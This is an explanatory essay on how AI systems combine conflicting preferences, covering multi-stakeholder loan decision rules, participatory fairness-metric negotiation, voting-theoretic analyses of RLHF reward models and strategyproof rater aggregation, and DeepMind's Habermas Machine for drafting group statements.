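For the loan test, Vineis and colleagues used public records from Lending Club, an American online lender. The possible actions were to grant the loan, grant a lower amount, or refuse, and the possible outcomes were full, partial or no repayment. The bank's reward depended on repayment. The applicant's reward depended on the benefit of getting the money minus the burden of repaying it. The regulator's reward combined financial stability with access to credit for vulnerable applicants. The benchmark was an imaginary "oracle" that was given each loan's outcome in advance and took the one action defined as ideal for that outcome. The results are averages over four runs with different random seeds.

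The simpler strategies tended to do well on accuracy but worse on demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates across groups. They also recommended a narrower range of actions. The compromise functions did better across the wider set of metrics. Part of this advantage is by design, since a rule that gives weight to a regulator who cares about access to credit should produce more equal access than one that doesn't. The test is better evidence that the software works as designed than that its loan decisions are good. Past records also can't show whether somebody who defaulted on a large loan would have repaid a smaller one.

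More training data or a more powerful model raised accuracy and profit for the single-objective strategies, but brought no comparable gains on the other metrics and did not clearly change how the compromise functions compared with one another. This makes sense, because even a perfect estimate of a borrower's default risk would not determine who should bear that risk.

The researchers also changed the rewards to make each party more self-interested. In the strictest version, the bank valued a loan only when it expected full repayment, and the applicant wanted the loan regardless of the chance of repaying it. The trade-off between performance and fairness became sharper.

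The invented example shows one way such a change can affect a decision. If the bank gets nothing from partial repayment or default, the smaller loan is worth only 0.24 to it. Suppose the applicant now values the full loan at 1, the smaller loan at 0.7 and refusal at 0. With fallbacks at zero, every rule in the table picks the full loan. The stricter bank ends up with the option it originally liked least, because its new rewards also give the smaller loan a low value.

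The second test used data from the Infant Health and Development Program, a randomised experiment on whether home visits improve infants' cognitive test scores. The data included 25 facts about each child and family, and the two possible actions were to treat or not to treat. The healthcare provider wanted better scores at a reasonable cost, the policy maker wanted better scores with extra weight on equity, and the parent wanted the child to do well. A baseline that maximised total scores recommended visits for everyone.

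Vineis and colleagues used this case mainly to show how each strategy spreads the benefits and burdens of treatment across groups of families. The case is a weak test of compromise because all three parties want the child to improve, the provider's costs are the main reason to withhold a visit, and there is no middle option between visiting and not visiting.

### Rewards that nobody stated

The researchers wrote all of these rewards themselves, as "prototypical stakeholder heuristics", rather than collecting them from banks, borrowers, regulators or parents. The reward models therefore learned to reproduce the researchers' formulas, whereas the Pittsburgh models learned from choices that participants had made. The researchers added random noise to imitate real variation. This varies the simulated applicants around a stereotype, but it can't show that the stereotype is wrong if, for instance,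 many real borrowers fear debt and would prefer a smaller loan. Vineis and colleagues list real deployments, in which people state their own preferences, as future work.

The sum, maximin and compromise programming also treat 0.3 on the common scale from 0 to 1 as equal for the bank and the applicant, even though the bank makes thousands of loans and this one might determine whether the applicant's business survives.

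The regulator's reward is one of three, so enough profit for the bank and enough benefit to the applicant can outweigh it. That is reasonable if the regulator only prefers wider access to credit. But if its reward stands for a law against discrimination, the rule trades legal compliance for profit. A law is better treated as a limit on the available options. The framework allows such constraints, but the loan test represents the regulator's aims as a reward.

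An earlier version of the framework assumed that stakeholders report their rewards sincerely. The current version adds a bound on how much damage false reports can do. Suppose some of the stakeholders can each shift their reported rewards by at most δ. The rule's overall score on the metrics is then at least

S − δG − δ²β / (2τ²μ²) − κτ

S is the score of a smoothed version of the rule, which picks actions partly at random, and τ is the amount of randomness. G measures how steeply the score responds to those stakeholders' reports, β measures how sharply that response can change, and μ is a margin that keeps rewards away from 0 and 1. The last term, κτ, covers the difference between the smoothed rule and the real one. The third term becomes very large when τ is small, and the last term becomes very large when τ is large. The best balance between them is at τ equal to the cube root of δ²β/(κμ²).

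Vineis and colleagues deliberately leave β and κ unspecified, so the bound does not yet give a figure for any actual loan system. The bound also covers a rule's performance over many cases, so a single applicant's decision can still flip after a very small change, as the Nash choice did when one reward moved by 0.02.

### The weights that choose the rule

A compromise function works on one case at a time, so it can't detect that a lender is refusing most young applicants. Only a measure taken over many decisions can, which is a good reason for testing the rules on metrics such as demographic parity. The difficulty is that somebody has to decide how much each metric counts. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that three rules give these results on past loans:

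| Rule | Profit, as % of the maximum | Gap in approval rates between groups, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | 70 | 12 |
| Nash | 64 | 6 |
| Maximin | 60 | 4 |

After rescaling, the sum rule scores 1 on profit and 0 on fairness, the Nash rule scores 0.4 and 0.75, and maximin scores 0 and 1. The sum rule has the highest weighted score if profit gets more than about 56 per cent of the weight, maximin does if profit gets less than about 38 per cent, and the Nash rule does in between. Whoever sets the weights therefore chooses the rule, and so determines many of the individual loan decisions.

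The result also depends on which other strategies are on the list. Suppose profit has 70 per cent of the weight, so that the sum wins with 0.70. Now add a strategy that only maximises the applicants' reward, with a profit of 20 and a gap of 8. It comes last with 0.15, but it stretches the profit scale, so the other three rules now score 1, 0.88 and 0.80 on profit, and their differences in fairness matter more. Maximin now wins with 0.86, while the sum stays at 0.70. The Borda count has a similar weakness. The framework includes such irrelevant options by design, because it uses single-stakeholder strategies as baselines.

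Vineis and colleagues call the weights "user-defined". The user of loan software is most likely the bank, which could put 70 per cent of the weight on profit and still describe every decision as a compromise between three parties. The metrics also count some of the parties' interests a second time, since profit is the bank's concern and equal approval rates are the regulator's, and the parties never bargained over the weights used in this second count. Letting them bargain over the weights would be fairer, but they would need a rule for that bargaining too.

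An ordinary loan model involves the same choice, though it is usually hidden. Vineis and colleagues show how every rule performs on every metric, so a bank's critics could at least see what it gave up, but only if the bank publishes the comparison.

### When people negotiate the measure of fairness

Another approach is to let people affected by the decisions choose the metric. In *EARN Fairness*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) tested a procedure called EARN (explain, ask, review and negotiate) with 18 people who had no AI background. The participants were aged 18 to 47 and recruited through public and university social media. The researchers treated them as "decision subjects", people whom an AI system might assess for credit. The example model rated applicants in a standard German dataset as good or bad credit risks, with 76 per cent accuracy.

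In a one-hour individual session, each person used an interactive program that explained eight fairness metrics, and then picked a top three. Three metrics proved popular:

- Conditional statistical parity requires equal approval rates for different groups among people who are alike in some relevant respect, such as having the same type of job. Seven people put it first.
- Counterfactual fairness requires that a decision stay the same if only a protected feature, such as the applicant's gender, changes. Six put it first.
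- Consistency requires similar applicants to get similar decisions. Five put it first.

Two people ranked counterfactual fairness and consistency joint first, so these counts overlap. Nobody put demographic parity first, although it is the most widely used metric in research and the fairness measure that Vineis and colleagues used for loans. Participants also set limits on how much unfairness they would accept. For differences between groups, the limits averaged about 9 percentage points and ranged from 0 to 30.

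Luo and colleagues then formed three teams of six, separating people with similar preferences, and gave each team an hour to agree on a metric. One member of the third team didn't attend. Everyone in a team had to approve the result. The researchers planned to use the Borda count if talks failed, but no team needed it.

The first team decided mostly by majority vote. It dropped the least popular metrics and then split three against three between conditional statistical parity and counterfactual fairness. One member objected that group metrics could favour one of two people with identical incomes because of their group. Another thought it selfish to look only at individuals. The team settled on a "hybrid" that applies conditional statistical parity first and uses counterfactual fairness to review the decision if somebody complains.

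In the second team, talking made agreement harder. The members took turns presenting and justifying their top three, but nobody changed their mind. Voting also failed because they accepted only unanimous decisions. One member then proposed using a group metric first and an individual one afterwards. All but one wanted counterfactual fairness as the individual metric, and the last member wanted consistency as well, so the team included both.

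The third team held a debate, with two members leading opposing sides and doing much of the talking. The team chose the same two metrics as the first team but ranked counterfactual fairness first, after one of the leaders argued that a model should remove bias before considering factors like employment.

The need for unanimity may explain why every team chose a combination. When each member has a veto, the easiest way to get everyone's consent is to include everyone's favourite. The participants also risked nothing by doing this, because no real loans depended on the answer.

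But the two metrics can conflict. Suppose among skilled workers the model approves 70 per cent of men and 55 per cent of women, because the women in the data have shorter credit histories. A model that ignores gender can satisfy counterfactual fairness and still have this gap. Giving women extra points would close the gap, but then changing an applicant's gender would change some decisions. The teams agreed on which metric comes first, but not on how much of one to give up for the other.

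Luo and colleagues also calculated what a simple tally would have produced. With 3 points for a first choice, 2 for a second and 1 for a third, conditional statistical parity gets 36, consistency 23 and counterfactual fairness 21. The tally ranks consistency above counterfactual fairness, although only one team included consistency and all three included counterfactual fairness. A member of the first team had argued against consistency because it is hard to explain which applicants count as similar, and a tally can't take account of an argument like that. But two confident speakers can't dominate a tally, and it would have avoided the second team's deadlock. Luo and colleagues are wary of relying on one because they regard it as a technical answer to a partly social problem.

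The people in the study were all one type of stakeholder, and none represented a bank or regulator. The teams might have found a hybrid much harder to reach if a lender who had to pay for it had taken part. The loan test included three types of stakeholder but involved no real people.

Later studies by the same group suggest that the list of eight metrics was itself limiting. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) asked 26 people to assess a credit model. Participants cared about many features beyond those the law protects, matched different metrics to different features, and sometimes wanted to design their own metrics.

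In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) let 18 people define their own fairness metrics. One participant measured the chance that the model approves a creditworthy foreign worker who has been late with payments. People could also combine metrics by requiring all of them, accepting any one, weighting them, or ranking them so that the second applies only if the model can't meet the first. The ranking option resembles the teams' hybrids, and the weights raise the same question as those in the loan framework. Each participant worked alone, so the study did not test how a group could combine 18 personal definitions of fairness into one.

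## Chatbots trained on pooled human ratings

The loan framework gives each party its own reward and combines the rewards with an explicit rule. Chatbot training also combines the preferences of people who disagree, but developers seldom present it that way. A chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained to produce text. Developers often shape its behaviour with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model towards outputs that human raters preferred in comparisons. Raters may want different things from a chatbot, and RLHF turns all their choices into one set of scores.

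### From comparisons to one score

Raters see a prompt with two possible answers and choose the better one. Developers then fit a single reward model to everyone's choices together, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(y beats z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Here r(y) is the score of answer y, and σ turns the gap between two scores into a probability, much as the curve in the Pittsburgh models did. An answer that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73 per cent chance of being chosen, and one that scores 5 points higher has a chance of over 99 per cent. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

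The LLM then generates answers, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting version. The penalty grows with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved.

The formula suits ratings from one person who sometimes makes mistakes. If 60 of 100 raters choose y over z, y's fitted score is about 0.41 higher than z's, whether all 100 people were nearly indifferent or 60 loved y and 40 hated it. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call the imaginary person behind such scores a "mythical user".

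### The voting rule inside the reward model

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when raters differ in ways not included in the reward model's input, called hidden context, the model's scores rank answers by Borda count. An answer's Borda count here is the probability that a random rater prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. When the scores fit the data as well as possible, a small change to any one of them brings no improvement. This requires each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, to equal its actual win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the answers that win most often get the highest scores.

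An example shows what this ranking can miss. Suppose 60 per cent of users mildly prefer answer X and 40 per cent strongly prefer answer Y:

| | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Y | 0.5 | 1 | **0.70** |

Suppose also that each user chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with their own utilities multiplied by a number β. A higher β means that people more reliably choose the answer they value more. At β = 10, the first group picks X 73 per cent of the time and the second almost never does, so X wins 0.6 × 0.73, or about 44 per cent, of all comparisons. The reward model therefore gives Y the higher score, which is correct by average utility. At β = 50, the first group picks X 99 per cent of the time, so X wins about 60 per cent of comparisons and the reward model ranks it first. The ranking switches at a β of about 16.

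Pooling ratings can give a worse result when raters are more consistent. If raters sometimes switch their choice between two responses they value almost equally, their split votes show that the preference is weak. If they always choose the response they value more, a difference in value of 0.1 produces the same votes as a difference of 1.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imaginary chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. RLHF therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money. They also prove that no method can always recover average utilities from anonymous comparisons, even with an unlimited number of them.

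The Borda result assumes unlimited data and a separate, freely adjustable score for each answer. A real reward model computes all its scores from shared parameters, which can make it worse than Borda. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, if scores are a weighted sum of fixed features, the model can rank an answer below one that every rater likes less. The weights have to fit all the comparisons at once, and the unanimous one may have little influence on the fit. Some developers also take a majority vote on each pair before training. Answers are then ranked by how many head-to-head majorities they win, so a 51 per cent majority counts as much as a unanimous one.

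Near-duplicate answers can change a Borda result, and they are a particular problem with LLMs because the models produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to give less weight to answers that have many close neighbours. This requires a definition of "close", and an automated measure may rate two answers as very similar even when they differ by the word "not".

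Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the effect of hidden context on real data. They used a public dataset in which raters judged half of the pairs of answers on helpfulness and the other half on harmlessness, so the hidden context was the instruction each rater had followed. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness data scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 52 per cent of these prompts, compared with 4 per cent for a model trained only on the harmlessness data and 25 per cent for one trained on both.

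Their remedy, distributional preference learning, trains the reward model to give each answer a range of scores instead of one. Ranking answers by a score near the bottom of that range cut the 25 per cent to 13 per cent, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 per cent. This resembles the maximin rule, since it rates an answer by how badly some raters might receive it. It works well when raters object that an answer is dangerous, but on a political question it could let a small group of objectors block any answer.

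### How much average utility can be lost

In the example with β at 50, the best achievable average utility is 0.70 and RLHF produces 0.36, a ratio of about 1.9. A method's distortion is the largest value this ratio can take, so a distortion of 1 would mean that the method always finds the best option. Gölz and colleagues calculated distortion for RLHF and for a rival method, Nash learning from human feedback, assuming that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that everyone has the same β, and that the number of comparisons is unlimited.

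| | No limit on how far training moves the model | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | At least about β for large β, at most of order β² | Can grow exponentially with β |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Best guarantee from one comparison per rater | About β/2 | About β/2 |

The exact form of β/2 here is

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is 1.08 at β = 1 and 5.0 at β = 10.

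The proof depends on the shape of σ, the curve that relates the chance of choosing an answer to the difference in utility. If σ were a straight line, differences in win rates would match differences in average utility exactly, up to a constant factor. But σ is steep near zero and then flattens. At β = 10, a utility gap of 0.01 raises the chance of winning by 2.5 percentage points. A gap of 1 is a hundred times larger but raises it by only 50 points, twenty times as much. Weak preferences can therefore count five times as much, per unit of utility, as strong ones.

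To see why no method can avoid this loss, suppose that 4.8 per cent of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. Everybody else values the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. At β = 10, every answer wins half of its comparisons with every other answer. The special answer has five times the average utility of any other, but the data do not distinguish it from the others.

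Collecting several comparisons from each rater could help by showing whether the same people keep taking the same side. But Gölz and colleagues proved that the limit still applies to any rule that gives little or no chance to an answer that would lose a majority vote against every other answer. Most respected voting rules have this property, so reaching a higher average could require a rule that sometimes picks such an answer.

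The results also apply to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that uses the same statistical method to rank AI models by visitors' choices between two anonymous answers. Gölz and colleagues note that, in the worst case, users could on average get far more value from a lower-ranked model than from the top one. This worst case doesn't show that any actual leaderboard or chatbot is that far from the best option.

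### Nash learning is not Nash bargaining

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed training without a single score for each answer. Their preference model takes two answers and predicts the probability that a random person prefers one to the other. A policy is the set of probabilities with which an LLM gives its possible answers. Nash learning looks for the policy π that does best against its toughest opponent π′:

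maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′)

The solution in Nash learning is a Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies, which means that neither side can do better by changing its policy alone. This is different from the Nash bargaining solution, which is also named after John Nash. Nash learning has no disagreement point or product of gains, and the players are two versions of an LLM competing for raters' approval rather than raters bargaining with each other.

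When majorities form a cycle, the equilibrium policy mixes the answers. Munos and colleagues give an example with three types of people, each of whom cares about only one comparison:

- Type 1 prefers answer 2 to answer 1.
- Type 2 prefers answer 1 to answer 3.
- Type 3 prefers answer 3 to answer 2.

If the three types make up 32, 34 and 34 per cent of the population, answer 1 narrowly has the highest Borda count, and RLHF without a penalty would always give it. If the shares change to 34, 33 and 33 per cent, RLHF switches entirely to answer 2. The equilibrium for the original shares gives the three answers with probabilities of 34, 34 and 32 per cent, and these probabilities change only slightly when the shares do.

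The mixture is less arbitrary than RLHF's choice, and a chatbot can easily carry it out because it already generates text partly at random. But each user gets only one answer, which may be the one they like least. When one answer beats every other by a majority, the equilibrium gives that answer every time. In the example with X and Y at β = 50, Nash learning would always give X, as RLHF does.

Its advantage is that the equilibrium policy is guaranteed to win at least half of its comparisons with every policy that training allows, including the one with the highest average utility. At β = 10, weak preferences can count at most five times as much as strong ones, so the equilibrium policy must achieve at least a fifth of that highest average.

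RLHF has no such protection when the training limit rules out the most popular answer. This example, again with β = 10, follows a construction by Gölz and colleagues:

| | Value to 999 people in 1,000 | Value to 1 person in 1,000 | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| G | 0 | 1 | 0.001 |
| H | 1 | 0 | 0.999 |

Suppose the model almost never writes H before training and the limit stops it from learning to, which leaves a choice between F and G. Also suppose that H appears in the comparison data 2,000 times as often as either of them, so F and G get their scores almost entirely from contests with H. G wins about 10 of every 10,000 such contests, because one person in every thousand strongly favours it, and F wins about 6. RLHF therefore scores G above F and delivers a hundredth of the utility F would have given. Nash learning uses the direct contest between F and G, which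 F wins 73 per cent of the time.

An LLM has far too many possible policies for the game to be solved exactly. Munos and colleagues instead train the LLM against a blend of its current and starting versions, using the preference model to pick the winning answer. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) identifies a possible instability in simpler forms of self-play and adds a step to stabilize training.

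### When ordinary RLHF does well

The example with F, G and H depends on a large mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the model gives. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) argue that this mismatch causes the exponential loss, rather than RLHF itself. They study a version of RLHF with reward clipping, which caps how extreme the learned scores can be.

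*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* measures the mismatch between the comparison data and the starting model by a number B, an upper bound on the natural logarithm of the ratio between how often an answer appears in the data and how often the model gives it. If some answer is 1,000 times as common in one as in the other, B is at least 6.9. In what the paper calls a representative regime, distortion grows roughly in proportion to β × B. When the comparisons come from the starting model's own answers, distortion is of order β, which matches the best possible guarantee up to a constant factor. The paper's lay summary calls the loss relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

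The paper's subtitle calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner", which seems fair under these conditions. A developer can nearly meet them by collecting ratings of its own model's current answers, but reusing comparisons of another model's answers is riskier. But "decent" is relative to a limit that every method faces, and at β = 10 that limit still allows a fivefold loss. The reply also defends RLHF only as a way to raise the average.

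### Different answers for different groups

Every method described so far gives all users the same policy. Many chatbots have user accounts with settings and a memory of earlier conversations, so they could treat users differently. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) uses this information to protect groups that developers name in advance.

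Training a separate policy for each group works if nobody belongs to more than one, but a user may be young, a parent and an expert at once. Twenty overlapping groups allow over a million combinations, most with too few people to train a policy on. GLHF, a method by Brodkey and colleagues, instead keeps one policy and one weight for each group and gives each user a weighted blend of the policies of all their groups. After each comparison a user makes, it updates the policies and weights of all that user's groups.

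They proved that, with enough data, each group's distortion is at most the factor that Gölz and colleagues found for the whole population. Each group's distortion is measured against the best single policy for that group. The data needed grows slowly with the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the smallest group's share. If nearly all members of a group have the same favourite answer, and the training limit allows it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

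One test used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. The people were sorted into six overlapping groups, which included one containing everybody and others based on age, gender and coffee expertise. The researchers treated rescaled ratings as utilities and used them to simulate a single comparison per person. A second test used six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?", rated by an LLM playing sixteen personas. The table shows the average distortion for whichever group did worst in each run.

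| | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF | **1.08** | **1.07** |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| GLHF with everybody in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Picking at random, with no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

For coffee, picking at random was better for the worst-off group than either method that trained one policy for everybody. Those methods raised average welfare but lowered it for several subgroups. Picking at random did badly on the sky question partly because two of the six answers were factually wrong.

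In the main tests, the simulated people always chose the option they had rated higher, a case for which the theory gives no guarantee. With some randomness in the choices (β = 4), the coffee figures were 1.09 for GLHF and 1.27 for Nash learning, so the advantage seems to hold with noisy choices. But the tests are small, no LLM learned to write new answers, and the researchers chose the coffee groups by judgment after looking at a reserved part of the data.

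GLHF also does well partly because it avoids compromise. It can serve one coffee to experts and another to everyone else, but it can't help when a city needs a single policy statement. It doesn't protect groups that nobody thought to name, either.

### Raters who misreport

All these guarantees assume that raters answer honestly. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the link with the Borda count gives raters a reason to answer dishonestly, since under that rule a false ranking can produce an outcome the rater prefers. A rater paid by the hour has little reason to do this, but a political group whose members' feedback goes into training might have one.

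Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied methods that estimate a separate reward for each rater. In one of their examples, answers have two features, which could stand for brevity and courtesy. One rater cares only about the first and the other only about the second. A balanced answer scores 0.5 on each, and a blunt one scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on courtesy. If both raters report honestly, the balanced answer has a total value of 1 and the blunt one 0.75, so a method that maximises the total picks the balanced answer.

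Now suppose the first rater pretends, through their choices, to dislike courtesy as much as they like brevity. The balanced answer then appears to be worth nothing to them, so its total falls to 0.5. The blunt answer wins, and the first rater gets 0.75 instead of 0.5. A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the welfare of the worst-off rater.

A single liar can do much more damage if everybody else's preferences are weak. The liar claims to care enormously about a feature that matters to nobody but is plentiful in the answer the liar slightly favours. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that this can reduce average welfare almost to zero even when a very good answer is available.

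A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem shows that, without further assumptions, a strategyproof method must always follow one rater, always choose between the same two answers, or select at random among rules of these kinds. Suppose each of 100 raters has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them and 0 to everyone else. Another answer is worth 0.99 to everyone. Following one rater gives an average value of 0.01, while choosing the shared answer gives 0.99. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, in general, a strategyproof method with k raters can do k times worse than the best policy.

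Their own proposal, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, gives up a little protection against lying in return for better results. MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate, the set of feature weights that makes a rater's recorded choices most probable. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate each rater's weights from that rater's own comparisons.
2. Work out a margin of error around each estimate.
3. For each feature, take the median of the raters' weights, considering every value within the margins of error.
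4. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

Medians are hard to manipulate. If five raters' weights for courtesy are −0.2, 0.1, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, the median is 0.5. The most enthusiastic rater can claim a weight of 100 without changing the median, whereas the average would rise from about 0.4 to about 20. That rater can change the median only by pretending to care less about courtesy, which moves the result away from what they want.

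Some incentive to lie remains because the method sees only a limited number of choices and has to estimate the weights. With d features and n comparisons per rater, the possible gain from lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), provided that the comparisons cover the full range of possible policies. The loss in average welfare has an upper bound of roughly

√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

leaving out constants and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the best policy. More raters shrink the first term, since the median of a large sample comes closer to the average under the paper's assumptions. They enlarge the second, so doubling the number of raters means that each must supply four times as many comparisons to keep it level.

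The proof also assumes that the LLM can adjust each feature independently, but real features are often linked. For instance, a more detailed answer is usually longer, so a rater who dislikes length might gain by misreporting their view of detail. The method also requires a record of which rater made each choice, which developers don't have if they pooled the data anonymously.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study strategyproof rules for combining people's reported preferences and leave aside how to estimate those preferences. One such rule takes a separate vote on each choice the system will face. Another is random dictatorship, which follows the preferences of one randomly chosen person. Nobody can gain by lying under random dictatorship, because a person's report matters only if that person is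 chosen, and the rule then follows it. Minorities also have a chance of getting their preferred outcome in proportion to their numbers. But in the example with 100 raters, random dictatorship still gives an average of 0.01, since it never picks the answer that everybody likes nearly as much as their favourite.

### What an average leaves out

Better data and honest raters would not necessarily protect a minority, because distortion measures only average utility. If the users who need Y are 5 per cent of the population instead of 40, the average utility is 0.57 for X and about 0.53 for Y. A method with a perfect distortion of 1 would then always give X. The minority would get zero utility, although switching to Y would lower each other user's utility by only 0.1. The average favours Y only if more than one person in eleven needs it.

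Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, say standard RLHF produces a "majoritarian compromise" that can marginalise minority views. They are developing methods that can maximise the welfare of the worst-off group, or an objective between that and average welfare. They also propose giving decision-makers a small set of policies that covers many possible rules, so that nobody has to commit to one definition of welfare in advance.

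Rules that depend on how welfare is distributed need more information from each rater. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but the first answer has the higher product of utilities. If each person makes only one comparison, the result is an even split, as it would be if everyone were indifferent. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to tell such populations apart. Anonymous data can therefore support these rules if developers record which choices came from the same person.

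Another approach is to maximise total welfare while capping how much any individual or group can lose compared with a random choice between the options. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to do this. In the example with a 5 per cent minority, a random choice between X and Y gives the minority 0.5 on average, and always choosing X gives them 0. If the cap is 0.2, the minority must get at least 0.3, so the chatbot has to give Y 30 per cent of the time. Each member of the majority then gets 0.03 less than if the chatbot always gave X. Someone still has to choose the cap, and a cap of 0.5 would allow the chatbot to give X every time.

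## The Habermas Machine: an AI mediator that drafts group statements

Human mediators show the parties a draft, ask what is wrong with it, and write another. Google DeepMind has built a system that does this for small groups of people who disagree about politics. By contrast, when developers train a chatbot on pooled ratings, the raters never see the resulting compromise and cannot object to it.

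### One text and many critics

Negotiators call the method the single negotiating text, or the one-text procedure. Simmons's *A History of Roger Fisher’s Single Negotiating Text* traces it to Roger Fisher, co-author of the negotiation handbook *Getting to Yes*. One drafter does all the writing, and the parties only criticise. According to *Overview of the One-Text Procedure*, they explain how and why the current draft is unacceptable, and the drafter revises it and asks for more criticism. People criticise readily, and their criticisms show what they need from an agreement.

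The best-known case is the Camp David summit of September 1978, where US President Jimmy Carter mediated between Egyptian President Anwar Sadat and Israeli Prime Minister Menachem Begin. According to DocsTeach, a teaching site of the US National Archives, the two leaders fell into heated arguments within days and stopped speaking, so Carter worked out proposals with one and then the other. A book from Brookings (2016) includes a first American draft from 10 September and the final accords from 17 September.

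According to The Cairo Review (2019), controlling the text let Carter lock in gains and gradually reduce the points of disagreement. Drafting also gives the drafter power to decide which objections to meet, though Sadat and Begin could still refuse to sign.

### How the system works

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe DeepMind's system, the Habermas Machine. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held, in their summary, that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. A group of about five people uses it as follows:

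1. Each member privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. An LLM reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate group statements.
3. A reward model takes one member's opinion at a time and predicts how that member would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners.
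5. The members rank these winning statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
6. Each member privately writes a critique of that statement. The LLM uses the critiques, the opinions and the statement to write new candidates, which go through the same two elections.
7. The members choose between the first statement and the revised one.

This takes about 15 minutes per question. The members never talk to one another. Mediators call such separate dealings with each party caucusing.

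The reward model learns from comparisons using the same Bradley-Terry formula that chatbot developers use, but it scores statements separately for each person, based on that person's opinion, rather than for one average user. The system uses these predictions only to choose which statements to show the group, and the members then vote on those statements.

### A Schulze election with three candidates

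The voting rule is the Schulze method, which starts from pairwise majorities and has a way of resolving cycles. Suppose seven people rank three statements:

- Three people rank X over Y over Z.
- Two people rank Y over Z over X.
- Two people rank Z over X over Y.

X beats Y by 5 to 2, Y beats Z by 5 to 2, and Z beats X by 4 to 3, so every statement loses to another one. The Schulze method also counts indirect wins, which are chains such as Y's path to X through Z. A chain's strength is the number of voters on the winning side of its weakest win, so this one has a strength of 4. X's direct win over Y has a strength of 5, which puts X ahead of Y. Z's direct win over X has a strength of 4, but X's chain to Z through Y has a strength of 5, so X is also ahead of Z and wins the election.

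With three candidates, this amounts to ignoring the narrowest majority in the cycle, as ranked pairs does. The two methods can give different results when there are more candidates.

Adding near-duplicate statements can change the winner under the Borda count, and Tessler and colleagues wanted a rule that avoids this. Suppose we add a slightly worse copy of Y to the example, and everyone ranks it just below Y. Under Borda, the winner changes from X to Y. Under Schulze, the copy loses to X by 5 to 2, just as Y does, and X still wins.

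### Why rankings replaced welfare functions

An earlier version of the system used scores instead of rankings. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, trained a reward model to score how much each person would agree with a statement. A welfare function then combined the scores u₁ to uₙ into one number:

W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

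The number α sets how strongly the function penalises inequality. At α = 0, W is the average score, so it ranks statements as the utilitarian sum would. At α = 1, a special case of the formula applies, and W is the nth root of the product of the scores, which gives the same ranking as the Nash bargaining solution with every fallback set to zero. As α grows without limit, W approaches the lowest score, as in the maximin rule.

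Suppose one statement scores 6, 6 and 2 with three people and another scores 4 with each of them. The first statement wins at α = 0 (4.7 to 4) and α = 1 (4.2 to 4), but the second wins at α = 2 (4 to 3.6).

In tests with real groups, however, the choice of welfare function made no reliable difference to average agreement or to the strongest dissenter's agreement. Bakker and colleagues note that the statements with the highest predicted average agreement already took account of both majority and minority views.

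The Habermas Machine treats one person's score as comparable with another's, a simplifying assumption that Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) call questionable in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*. They add that it may make the system more vulnerable to people who greatly overstate how much they like or dislike a statement.

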